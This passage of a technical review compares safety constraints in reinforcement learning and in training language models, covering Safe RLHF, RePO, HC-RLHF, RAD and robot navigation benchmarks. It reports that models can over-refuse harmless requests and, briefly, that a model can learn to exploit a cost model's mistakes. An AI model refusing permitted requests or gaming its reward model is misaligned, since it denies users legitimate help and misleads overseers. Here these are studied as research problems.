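The sudden gust that pushes a drone into a wall is a harder case. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) study systems subject to random disturbances at every step. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, they can be any size, and given enough time the system will leave its safe region with probability one. A known upper bound on the disturbances may make it possible to guarantee safety again, but Mestres and colleagues object that such bounds are uncommon in practice and make controllers too cautious.

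Methods that handle unbounded disturbances guarantee safety only with a stated probability over a limited time. If a controller keeps the system safe at each step with probability at least 1 − δ, it keeps it safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴴ. To guarantee a 99% probability of safety over 1,000 steps, δ can be no more than about one in 100,000. This is a chance constraint, so the objection that not every episode can be guaranteed to comply still holds when disturbances are unbounded.

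Some researchers have claimed that a controller can guarantee safety under random disturbances with certainty. So, Clark and Fan (2023) use a toy example in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* to show that one such theorem, from 2021, is false. They prove that a different type of controller does keep a system safe with probability one, but this guarantee depends on how strongly the controller can steer compared with the noise near the edge of the safe region. They also discuss the role of controls with no upper limit, which real motors cannot provide.

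### Learning without a first mistake

Without prior knowledge, breaches early in training are as hard to rule out under a per-episode constraint as under an average one. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that Sauté RL doesn't prevent them, because the policy learns from penalties that follow a breach. A related method, Simmer, varies the budget during training, and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reports that it made exploration safer in experiments.

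Other answers rely on prior knowledge or a simulator. Castellano and colleagues assume a simulator that can try any action in any state. To compute minimal budgets, they only need to learn which transitions are possible, not how likely each one is. This takes few samples unless some transitions are very rare. With 100 states, four actions and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 1,430 samples of each action in each state if the rarest transition has a probability of 1%, and about 14 million if its probability is one in a million.

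*RECREG* (2026) uses a shield, which replaces risky actions with those of a backup policy. The designer divides a total risk ε among the steps. If the backup policy is safe from the starting state with probability at least 1 − ε, then so is the shielded system. Instead of a backup policy, MASE needs error margins that are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. Such margins are possible only if the costs follow a pattern that lets the system predict the cost of an action it has not tried.

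These guarantees aren't certain, but MASE's is stronger than a chance constraint with the same δ. If δ is 5%, a chance constraint allows about 50 breaches in 1,000 episodes. With MASE, 5% is the probability that an error margin is wrong somewhere. No episode has a breach if all the margins are right, but the guarantee doesn't limit the number of breaches if any margin is wrong.

### Penalties that are large but finite

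In theory, Sauté RL uses an infinite penalty. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the best policy under this penalty has a finite expected loss, it complies with probability one and earns the highest reward of all compliant policies. In practice, the penalty has to be finite, so the policy may accept a small risk of a breach in exchange for more reward. Suppose a shortcut adds 3 to the reward but has a 1% chance of causing a breach with a penalty of 200. The expected penalty is only 2, so the policy takes the shortcut. With a penalty of 1,000 it would avoid the shortcut, but if the chance of a breach were 0.1%, the expected penalty would be only 1 and it would take the shortcut again.

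Sootla and colleagues reply that the best achievable result approaches that of the infinite penalty as n grows. But a very large n can disrupt learning. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of unusually costly episodes, but raising n to 10,000 or more increased that number again. They attribute the increase to numerical problems, since ordinary rewards in this task are no larger than 1 per step. The differences were small. With a budget of 40, the 95th percentile of cost stayed between 39.4 and 39.7 for every n they tried.

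A finite penalty can be exact in some settings. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof of this for P3O, a penalty method, but adds that the practical version of P3O relies on a sample-based approximation. The proof doesn't cover strict constraints, because P3O limits expected cost.

McMahan and Zhu avoid penalties. Their exact method removes every action that could take the running total over budget, then maximises reward over the remaining actions. This enforces the budget exactly, provided the designer knows every cost an action can cause, including the rare ones.

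## Does averaging over prompts leave unsafe answers in language models?

A chatbot's unusually cautious answer to one user does nothing for another user who receives instructions for a crime, so it is hard to see why one answer should offset the other. Yet the best-known method for training language models under a safety constraint limits average cost. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adapted this method from safe reinforcement learning to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

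### How Safe RLHF scores an answer

A single preference score mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed plan is the more helpful answer, but a refusal is less harmful. They therefore asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each answer as safe or harmful. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Crowdworkers agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

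From these data, Dai and colleagues trained two models. The reward model predicts helpfulness and the cost model predicts harm. Costs are signed, with zero as the safety line: an answer with a positive cost is unsafe, and one with a cost of zero or less is safe. To fix the position of zero, the cost model treats it as the cost of an imaginary borderline answer. The probability that an answer with cost C falls on the harmful side is then

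P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−C)).

A cost of 5 corresponds to an estimated probability of harm of 99.3%, a cost of −5 to 0.7% and a cost of −10 to about 0.005%. Going from −5 to −10 doubles the surplus but lowers the probability by less than one percentage point. A large surplus mostly reflects the cost model's very high confidence that an answer is safe.

### Why Safe RLHF limits the mean

Dai and colleagues start from the strictest version of the problem, which is to maximise expected reward subject to C ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer that the model might give. They then replace it, because guaranteeing safety for all possible answers is not straightforward with reinforcement learning. The replacement is

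E[C] + m ≤ 0,

where the average covers both prompts and answers, and m is a margin for controlling how often harmful answers occur. The rest is the Lagrangian training described earlier.

A language model builds an answer from tokens (words or parts of words), and it normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. Some unsafe answer is therefore always possible, so a strict constraint on every possible answer would reject every such model. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, also relax the strict constraint to a limit on expected cost, for much the same reason, and cite several other groups that do so. A developer could instead filter out answers with a positive cost. Dai and colleagues recommend checks before and after generation as a supplement to training, but a filter of this kind would let through any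 unsafe answer that the cost model fails to flag.

In their own experiment, they used the average constraint to train Alpaca-7B, a small model with seven billion parameters, in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that had exposed weaknesses to the training set. According to human labels, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and people also found the final model much more helpful than the original. A model trained with a limit on the mean can evidently have a low rate of harm, but it is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the constraint and how much from the new prompts.

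Like any average, the constraint also depends on the mix of prompts, and signed costs make this dependence stronger. Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix in each round, combining prompts unrelated to safety, safety prompts that the model already handled well and ones that it didn't. Suppose a model's answers to 100 dangerous prompts have an average cost of 5. Adding 100 harmless prompts with an average cost of −10 lowers the overall mean to −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero without changing any of its answers.

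### Safety compensation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". In its example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The mean is −2.5, so the model meets the average constraint even though the second answer is unsafe. The cost model sets no lower limit on cost, so the earlier bound for signed costs allows almost any share of answers to be unsafe.

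Compensation also affects training. Once the mean is below the limit, the multiplier falls, which weakens the penalty on the unsafe answer. Training can then increase reward by reducing the safety margin on the first prompt, while the weaker penalty does little to correct the unsafe answer to the second.

To see whether this happens in practice, Peng and colleagues chose three sets of training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's mean cost was above zero, close to zero and below zero. Nearly half of its answers on the third set were unsafe, even though the mean was within the limit. They trained the model on each set five times, both with Safe RLHF and with their own method, RePO. On the third set, Safe RLHF made the model no safer, while RePO steadily reduced the number of unsafe answers. By the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared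 with a few under RePO.

This is direct evidence of compensation, because the model already satisfied the average constraint when training began. But Peng and colleagues chose the prompts so that it would. On their ordinary test prompts, Alpaca-7B started with a mean cost of 6.24, so an average constraint would at first have pushed it towards safer answers.

### How RePO penalises unsafe answers

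RePO (Rectified Policy Optimization) replaces each cost with its positive part and maximises

E[R] − λE[max(0, C)],

minus a further penalty for moving too far from the original model. The new cost term is still an average, but safe answers contribute zero to it instead of a negative number. It can therefore be zero only if every answer is safe. Peng and colleagues prove that the problem is equivalent to the strict constraint if λ can grow without limit. In each training round, the algorithm does the following:

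1. Generate an answer to each prompt in a batch and score it with the reward and cost models.
2. Put answers with a cost of zero or less in a safe group and the others in an unsafe group.
3. For the safe group, update the model to increase reward only. For the unsafe group, update it to increase reward and reduce cost, with λ as the relative weight on cost.
4. Raise λ in proportion to the average positive part of the batch, up to a fixed maximum.

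The split is needed because the update uses advantages instead of raw costs. An advantage measures how an answer compares with what the model is expected to produce. An answer can have a lower cost than expected and still be unsafe, so taking the positive part of the advantage would not pick out the unsafe answers.

In the example with costs of −10 and +5, the average positive part is 2.5. With the step size of 0.1 that Peng and colleagues used for Alpaca-7B, λ would rise from its starting value of 1 to 1.25. Safe RLHF would lower its multiplier after the same batch, because the mean cost is −2.5.

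Unlike an ordinary multiplier, λ never falls. Peng and colleagues avoid the usual Lagrangian method because its theory requires that some policy meet the limit with a margin, which is impossible when the limit is zero. In practice, they cap λ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for the other model they trained. Enough extra reward may therefore still outweigh some risk of an unsafe answer, as with the finite penalties of Sauté RL.

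### How much safer RePO was

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on two language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They included SACPO, which also limits expected cost but learns directly from preferred and rejected answers, without reinforcement learning. The first three columns of results come from the reward and cost models, and the last comes from the judgement of GPT-4o, a larger language model.

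| Model and method | Change in mean reward | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before safety training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
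| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

These figures come from the February 2025 version of the paper. Peng and colleagues published the final version at the NeurIPS conference later that year, with the same overall conclusion.

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has a mean cost almost seven units below the limit, yet the same cost model classifies 23% of its answers as unsafe. With RePO, 8.5% are unsafe. But RePO's mean cost is also much lower, so some of the difference may simply reflect more effective training against cost.

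The Alpaca results separate the two explanations somewhat better. The mean costs under Safe RLHF and RePO differ by only 1.35, but the share of unsafe answers falls from 9.4% under Safe RLHF to 3.9% under RePO. One would expect this pattern if RePO's main advantage were its focus on the answers above the safety line.

The experiments comparing RePO with Safe RLHF were not matched closely enough to isolate the effect of the positive part, although Peng and colleagues argue that the comparison does this because the positive part is the main difference between the algorithms. On Llama, the learning rate for the language model was 2.5 times as high with RePO as with Safe RLHF. For Alpaca-7B, they used the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released after the first of their three rounds instead of training their own, so it is not the model with a harm rate of 2.5%.

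The scoring favours every method that trained against the cost model, because the same cost model judged the results. A language model can learn to exploit a cost model's mistakes, and scoring with that cost model won't reveal them. Dai and colleagues report that their first-round cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly, an error rate of 4.4%. RePO's remaining 3.9% of unsafe answers on Alpaca-7B is smaller than that, so it may reflect the cost model's errors as much as the safety of the answers.

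GPT-4o, used as a partly independent check, ranked RePO first on both models. RePO is designed to make every answer safe, but GPT-4o rated 28% of its Alpaca answers and 31% of its Llama answers as unsafe. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of the cost model, because most of the prompts came from other datasets. They covered physical safety, hate speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions.

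Both models are also very small by current standards and had received little safety training. At the start, they gave unsafe answers to more than half of the test prompts. Compensation might be rarer in a model that already refuses most dangerous requests, or it might just be harder to detect, because a few unsafe answers would barely change the mean.

### More confidence in the same mean

One response to the weaknesses of Safe RLHF has been to make its guarantee more reliable. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, point out that a model can appear to meet the average constraint on its training data and still violate it on new prompts. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside for a final test. It trains on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard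 deviation to the mean cost. It then computes an upper confidence bound from n test answers:

upper bound = mean cost + t × s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of their costs and t depends on the desired confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a model whose true mean cost is over the limit is at most δ, which the developer chooses. The proof assumes that the sample mean follows a bell curve and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

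The confidence level applies only to the mean. Suppose 80% of a model's answers have a cost of −10 and 20% have a cost of +5. The mean is −7 and the standard deviation is 6. With 4,000 test answers and δ = 10%, the upper bound is about −6.9. The model passes easily, although a fifth of its answers are unsafe. A larger test would make the developer more certain that the mean is about −7, but it would not reduce the share of unsafe answers.

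HC-RLHF met its guarantee in experiments. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 10%, it never returned a model whose mean cost exceeded the limit. In a single trial with five progressively stricter limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met only the first three.

Chittepu and colleagues (2025) also report that between 97% and 99% of HC-RLHF's answers were safe by their cost model. But they trained that model only on comparisons between answers, without the safe and harmful labels that Dai and colleagues used. Adding 10 to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so this training doesn't make zero the dividing line between safe and harmful answers. The percentages are useful for comparing methods that share the cost model, but are not reliable estimates of how many answers a person would consider safe.

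Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a positive part as RePO does, but they apply it after averaging. Their penalty is proportional to

max(0, E[C] − d),

whereas RePO's is proportional to E[max(0, C)]. With costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, the first expression is zero and the second is 2.5. Pandit and colleagues state that their constraint holds in expectation and not for each answer. They argue that a limit on each answer would require optimising against the worst violation, which makes training brittle. That is a fair objection to penalising only the single worst answer, but RePO avoids it by averaging the violations.

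Their cost model does reduce compensation in another way. It is a classifier that scores each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers more likely to be unsafe. With a limit of 0.05, even a perfectly safe answer is only 0.05 below the limit, so it takes 19 of them to offset one answer with a score of 1. Converting the costs of −10 and +5 into probabilities of harm with the earlier formula has a similar effect. The probabilities average 49.7%, which correctly suggests that about half the answers are unsafe. Much of the problem with Safe RLHF's average therefore comes from its cost scale, which lets a very safe answer fall far below the limit and offset very unsafe ones.

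### Limiting the share of examples that get worse

Language models can also lose safe behaviour when a developer trains them for a new task. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, try to prevent this with a chance constraint. They take a set of prompts with safe answers and measure how much less likely the model becomes to give each of those answers:

degradation = log(probability before training) − log(probability now).

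At most a share α of the examples may have a degradation above a threshold τ. In the main experiments, α is 5% and τ is 0.1. A degradation of 0.1 means that the probability of the safe answer has fallen by about 10%.

They support this choice with a short proposition. If mean degradation is limited to μ, a share α of examples can still exceed any higher threshold τ, as long as α × τ is less than μ. The proof gives those examples a degradation just above τ and all others zero, so no example has to improve to offset them. For instance, with a mean limit of 0.1 and a threshold of 1, 9% of examples could each have a degradation of 1.1, for a mean of 0.099.

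A yes-or-no count is hard to train on, because a small change to the model usually leaves it unchanged. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a ramp that is never smaller:

max(0, 1 + 10 × (degradation − 0.1)).

This simplifies to 10 × max(0, degradation), so limiting its average to 0.05 limits the average positive part of degradation to 0.005. The chance constraint in these experiments is therefore enforced through the same kind of quantity that RePO penalises. This limit is also much stricter than the original count. If 4% of examples had a degradation of 1 and the rest had none, the model would meet the chance constraint, but the average positive part would be 0.04, eight times the limit.

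Before each update, the algorithm checks whether the step would bring the model too close to the limit, and if so it makes the smallest correction that avoids this. The theory guarantees compliance only if the algorithm can compute the constraint exactly. In practice it estimates the constraint from small batches, so violations remain possible.

To test the method, Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three models on safe answers and then on a new task with training data that was half harmful. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and seven existing defences on sentiment classification, news classification and school mathematics. A separate classifier judged the models' answers to 700 harmful prompts. These are the mathematics results, averaged over three runs:

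| Model | Harmful answers: before task training | Ordinary training | Chance constraint | Accuracy: before task training | Ordinary training | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The constraint kept harm close to its earlier level on all three models, but two of them were considerably less accurate than with ordinary training. The loss of accuracy was smaller on the classification tasks, and harm again stayed near its earlier level. Some of the other defences were just as safe or slightly safer on mathematics, but the models trained with them learned less of the task.

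Preserving a model's earlier level of safety is a weak guarantee if that level was poor. Before the new task began, preliminary training on safe answers had raised the share of Llama's answers to harmful prompts that were harmful from 55.3% to 78.6%. A limit on degradation can't correct this, because it measures every example against the model produced by that training.

The experiments also don't show that a chance constraint works better than an average constraint, because none of the seven other defences is the same algorithm with a limit on mean degradation. Without that comparison, the experiments can't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the new way of correcting updates.

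### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Chittepu and colleagues (2026) propose Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares a model's entire distribution of costs with that of a reference model. With each model's answers sorted by cost, the new distribution dominates the reference distribution if its cost is no higher at every percentile. Its mean and its CVaR at every level are then no higher either.

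This would be a demanding standard, but RAD's actual constraint is weaker. With q(u) for the cost at percentile u, it requires

the integral of max(0, q_ref(u) − q_new(u)) from u = 0 to u = 1 ≥ κ,

where κ is the required improvement. The integral adds up the percentiles at which the new model is better and counts those at which it is worse as zero. The constraint can therefore hold while the most harmful answers become more harmful.

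Suppose every answer of the reference model has a cost of 0, and κ is 10, as in the experiments. A new model has a cost of −12 in 90% of its answers and 200 in the other 10%. The improvements add up to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the new model meets the constraint. But the cost of its worst tenth of answers has risen from 0 to 200, and its mean cost has risen from 0 to 9.2, so it would have failed even a limit on the mean.

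Putting more weight on the highest percentiles makes it harder to pass by improving only ordinary answers, but worsening still counts as zero. Chittepu and colleagues' theorem therefore guarantees a lower risk only if the total worsening is small enough. They say this total typically approaches zero near the end of training. A direct upper limit on worsening would protect the top percentiles even when that doesn't happen.

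Percentiles also don't show which prompts get unsafe answers. If two prompts with costs of −10 and +5 swap costs, the distribution stays the same, but the prompt that used to get a safe answer now gets an unsafe one. A developer who wants to preserve safe behaviour on each prompt would need something like Entesari and Fazlyab's measure of degradation.

RAD's practical results are better than the constraint alone would suggest. Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven weightings of the percentiles, and judged the answers with the cost model used in training. Five of the seven weightings produced a higher share of safe answers than Safe RLHF, which produced 93%. Counting only the worst 10% of the distribution produced 97%, and four other weightings produced between 94% and 96%. Equal weights produced 92%, and concentrating the weight around the 90th percentile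 produced 88%.

The version with 97% safe answers had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF. A developer who chose between the two by mean cost would have picked the model with more than twice as many unsafe answers. This is stronger evidence against using the mean to measure safety than the comparison with RePO, where the method with more safe answers also had the lower mean cost.

On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that neither method had used in training, the difference was smaller. GPT-4o-mini rated that RAD version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts, more harmful on 25%, and tied on the rest. The margin is well within the variation between training runs.

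### Do stricter rules cause more refusals of harmless requests?

A model that refuses everything satisfies any of these safety constraints. A rule for every answer might therefore make models refuse more harmless requests, but Safe RLHF's average constraint can also encourage excess caution, because it gives credit for making already safe answers safer. With a multiplier of 1, lowering such an answer's cost from −1 to −10 is worth nine units of reward, so a model may gain by giving blander answers to harmless questions. RePO gives no credit for that change. Peng and colleagues accordingly see overly restrictive answers as part of safety compensation, alongside the unsafe answers that they offset.

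Mistakes in the cost model could have the opposite effect. Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The answer says it can't be done without a lockpick and advises calling a locksmith, yet the cost model rates it as unsafe. Other answers can offset such a false alarm under an average constraint, but a rule for every answer penalizes each false alarm, so the model may learn to avoid the whole subject.

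Pandit and colleagues blame part of the problem on how the cost model learns. With k answers to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels. If all the answers are safe, the comparisons still push up the cost of the least safe one, and this may outweigh its safety label. In their worked example, a safe answer gets a cost above zero with only five answers. Even if the cost model makes no mistakes, a language model can generalise too broadly. For example, it may learn to refuse dangerous chemistry questions and then also refuse ordinary ones that look similar.

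The experiments don't settle which effect is larger, because the main comparisons measured helpfulness instead of how often the models refused harmless requests. RePO raised the mean reward of both models slightly, while Safe RLHF lowered it, which is some evidence that RePO didn't make the models refuse requests in general. But the test prompts were chosen largely for their relevance to safety, and an average reward can hide refusals just as an average cost can hide unsafe answers. GPT-4o also preferred RePO's answers, but it was instructed to prioritize harmlessness.

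In helpfulness comparisons, Safe RLHF beat three of RAD's seven versions, including the one with 97% safe answers, and roughly tied with the other four. Pandit and colleagues come closest to the question with XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests with alarming wording, such as how to kill a computer process. Their cost model scored between 0.91 and 0.96, which suggests that it can tell such requests apart from dangerous ones. The scores don't show how often a language model trained with the cost model would refuse the harmless requests.

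A direct test would train one copy of a model with an average constraint and another with RePO's penalty until both gave equally few unsafe answers to dangerous prompts, then count how often each refused harmless prompts. Whether a refusal should earn any safety credit is a separate question about what the cost should measure.

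## Can the worst episodes be brought within budget without losing performance?

A limit on the worst episodes is of little use if every policy that meets it fails at the task. With simulated robots, an evaluator can measure reward and cost separately in every episode and so see how much reward falls as safety improves. Tetteh and Fleming first measured how bad the worst episodes were under standard algorithms, then looked for ways to bring those episodes within budget while keeping reward similar.

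They used navigation and locomotion tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, and tested each finished policy without the random actions it uses to explore. The budget was again 25, and a policy was "tail-safe" if the worst ten of its 100 test episodes averaged no more than that.

### Standard algorithms on navigation tasks

The five standard algorithms all limit mean cost. Three combine Lagrangian training with an ordinary learning algorithm (SAC, TRPO or PPO), and the other two are CPO and FOCOPS. In PointGoal1, a robot must reach a series of goals without entering hazards, whose positions change each episode. PointGoal2 is a harder version of the same task. In PointButton1, the robot must press the right buttons among fixed and moving obstacles.

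| Task | Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
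| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

None of these results is tail-safe. The worst 10% of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

CPO on PointGoal1 is the only combination whose average hid the failure. Its mean cost of 19 is within budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for almost three quarters of its total cost. The other eight combinations exceeded the budget even on the mean, so an evaluator who looked only at means would have underestimated the problem but still rejected them.

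Tetteh and Fleming found two more hidden failures on PointPush1, where the robot has to push an object to a goal. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a worst-10% average of 76, and a newer method had a mean of 20 and a worst-10% average of 204. The worst-10% average can be at most ten times the mean, and both results are close to that limit, so nearly all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. But both methods earned almost no reward on this task, and CPO earned little on PointGoal1, so an evaluator would have had reason to reject all three without looking at their worst episodes.

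### Stricter constraints on the same tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

- Feasibility gating (13 runs) trains a network to predict whether the robot can still avoid a violation. In the most direct version, the policy pursues reward where the prediction is favourable and only reduces risk elsewhere.
- Budget as state (four runs) is the Sauté RL method of showing the policy its unspent budget.
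- A tail-driven multiplier (12 runs) is Lagrangian training in which the penalty depends on the worst recent episodes, or on the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
- A distributional critic (nine runs) predicts 32 percentiles of future cost for each action, and training penalises the highest of them.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, reward fell towards zero, while the worst-10% average on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, that average stayed between 200 and 420 under the two kinds of constraint tested there. Among the methods with a multiplier, only settings that barely penalised cost kept a high reward, and their mean costs were far over budget.

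On PointGoal1, ordinary SAC-Lagrangian did better than the heavily constrained policies on both measures, with a reward of 25.4 and a worst-10% average of 116. Those policies lost reward without doing better in the worst episodes, which suggests that training went wrong. One possible reason, offered by Tetteh and Fleming, is that when hazards lie where the robot has to go, a penalty for approaching them also penalizes doing the task. A robot that stops pursuing its goal isn't necessarily safe either, since it may come to rest inside a hazard and incur a cost at every remaining step.

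### When caution stops a system from finding the safe route

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of training that misses a good policy. An agent in a small maze can take a short route, which costs 20 if a guard is present and 2 otherwise, or a long route, which always costs 4. The cost limit is 5. A guard is present in 10% of episodes, so the short route has a mean cost of 3.8 and satisfies an average constraint. Its mean cost over the worst 5% of episodes is 20, so a tail constraint allows only the long route.

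WCSAC, the tail-constrained method described earlier, found the long route in only three of ten training runs. In other runs it could get stuck and take neither route, because its cautious policy also limited exploration. The paper's own method, ORAC, keeps the tail constraint but collects data with a policy that explores more, favouring actions whose reward might be high and whose safety cost might be low. It found the long route in eight of ten runs.

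ORAC also did well on a modified PointGoal1, with a cost budget of 10 and episodes of 400 steps. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits mean cost, earned a reward of 35.1, but the worst quarter of its episodes had an average cost of 31.0. ORAC reduced that average to 10.0 and still earned a reward of 32.8, about 7% less. WCSAC came close, with an average cost of 10.6 in its worst quarter and a reward of 32.1.

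This is good evidence that hazards in a navigation task don't by themselves make the worst episodes uncontrollable. But the test was easier than Tetteh and Fleming's in that it used the worst quarter of episodes instead of the worst tenth, and allowed five million training steps instead of one million. On PointButton1, ORAC narrowly missed the limit, with a worst-quarter average of 12.7, and its reward was 11.2 compared with 14.6 for SAC-Lagrangian.

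Meeting the limit reduced performance much more in a third task, where the system had to keep a building at a comfortable temperature through random power cuts while drawing little electricity from the grid. ORAC reduced the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes from 861 to 703, within the limit of 720, but the penalty for electricity demand more than doubled.

### Success on locomotion

In Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion tasks, which reward forward movement and limit speeding, several methods met the tail limit and kept a good reward. One was OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from ORAC. They also tested a version of it that penalises only mean cost.

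| Method | HalfCheetah: reward | Worst 10% | Hopper: reward | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian (mean) | 3,255 | 597 | 1,164 | 97 |
| WCSAC (tail) | 2,756 | 0 | 1,016 | 180 |
| OQ-SAC (tail) | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC, mean-cost version | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |

The mean-cost version did at least as well as the full method, although the HalfCheetah rewards aren't directly comparable because the full method had half as much training. On Hopper, WCSAC failed badly despite its tail constraint. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on Ant and in four of five on Walker2d.

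Simple arithmetic helps to explain why a limit on the mean can be enough. Since costs are never negative,

CVaR(α) ≤ E[C] / α.

A mean cost of 2.5 or less guarantees an average cost of 25 or less over the worst 10% of episodes. On Ant and Walker2d, the mean costs of OQ-SAC and SAC-Lagrangian were all between 0.9 and 2.9. These policies kept the cost of their worst episodes down by almost never speeding, and they left most of the budget unused.

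A designer can try to bring the worst episodes within budget by training with a lower limit than the real one. In single training runs, SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a target of 10, earning a reward of 1,693, and on Hopper with a target of 5, earning 1,000. The HalfCheetah reward is well below OQ-SAC's.

### Safe episodes that are also rewarding

Tetteh and Fleming propose that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In a further test of 200 episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every episode on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% of episodes on Walker2d. The typical safe episode on these tasks earned a high reward. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost nothing, and on PointButton1, only 7% of all episodes were safe and earned a high reward.

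The proposal is plausible but partly circular. A tail-safe policy keeps at least 90% of its episodes within budget, so if it earns a high reward, most of that reward must come from safe episodes. Finding safe, rewarding episodes in such a policy therefore explains little. The proposal would be more informative if a designer could measure these episodes early in training and use them to predict whether a tail constraint will work.

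To test the idea within one task, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and trained OQ-SAC once for each number:

| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within budget | Reward in those episodes | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

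The tail got worse as the number of hazards increased, except in the run with two hazards. No run was tail-safe. Even in the single-hazard run, 90% of episodes were safe and earned a high reward, so frequent safe, high-reward episodes are not enough to make a policy tail-safe. All five runs used the same penalty on cost, so a heavier penalty might have brought the single-hazard policy within budget.

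The run with two hazards had the highest share of safe episodes, but its worst 10% of episodes still had an average cost of 116.2, far over budget. Its six unsafe episodes must therefore have had an average cost of at least 177. The robot also earned no reward.

The evidence for the proposal is also limited. Most results come from three training runs per method, but the hazard test and the 38 runs with stricter constraints tried each setting only once. Each estimate of the tail uses only ten episodes. At least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task, but none did on any navigation task, so any difference between the two kinds of task could be the cause.

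### Does the price depend on the task or on the method?

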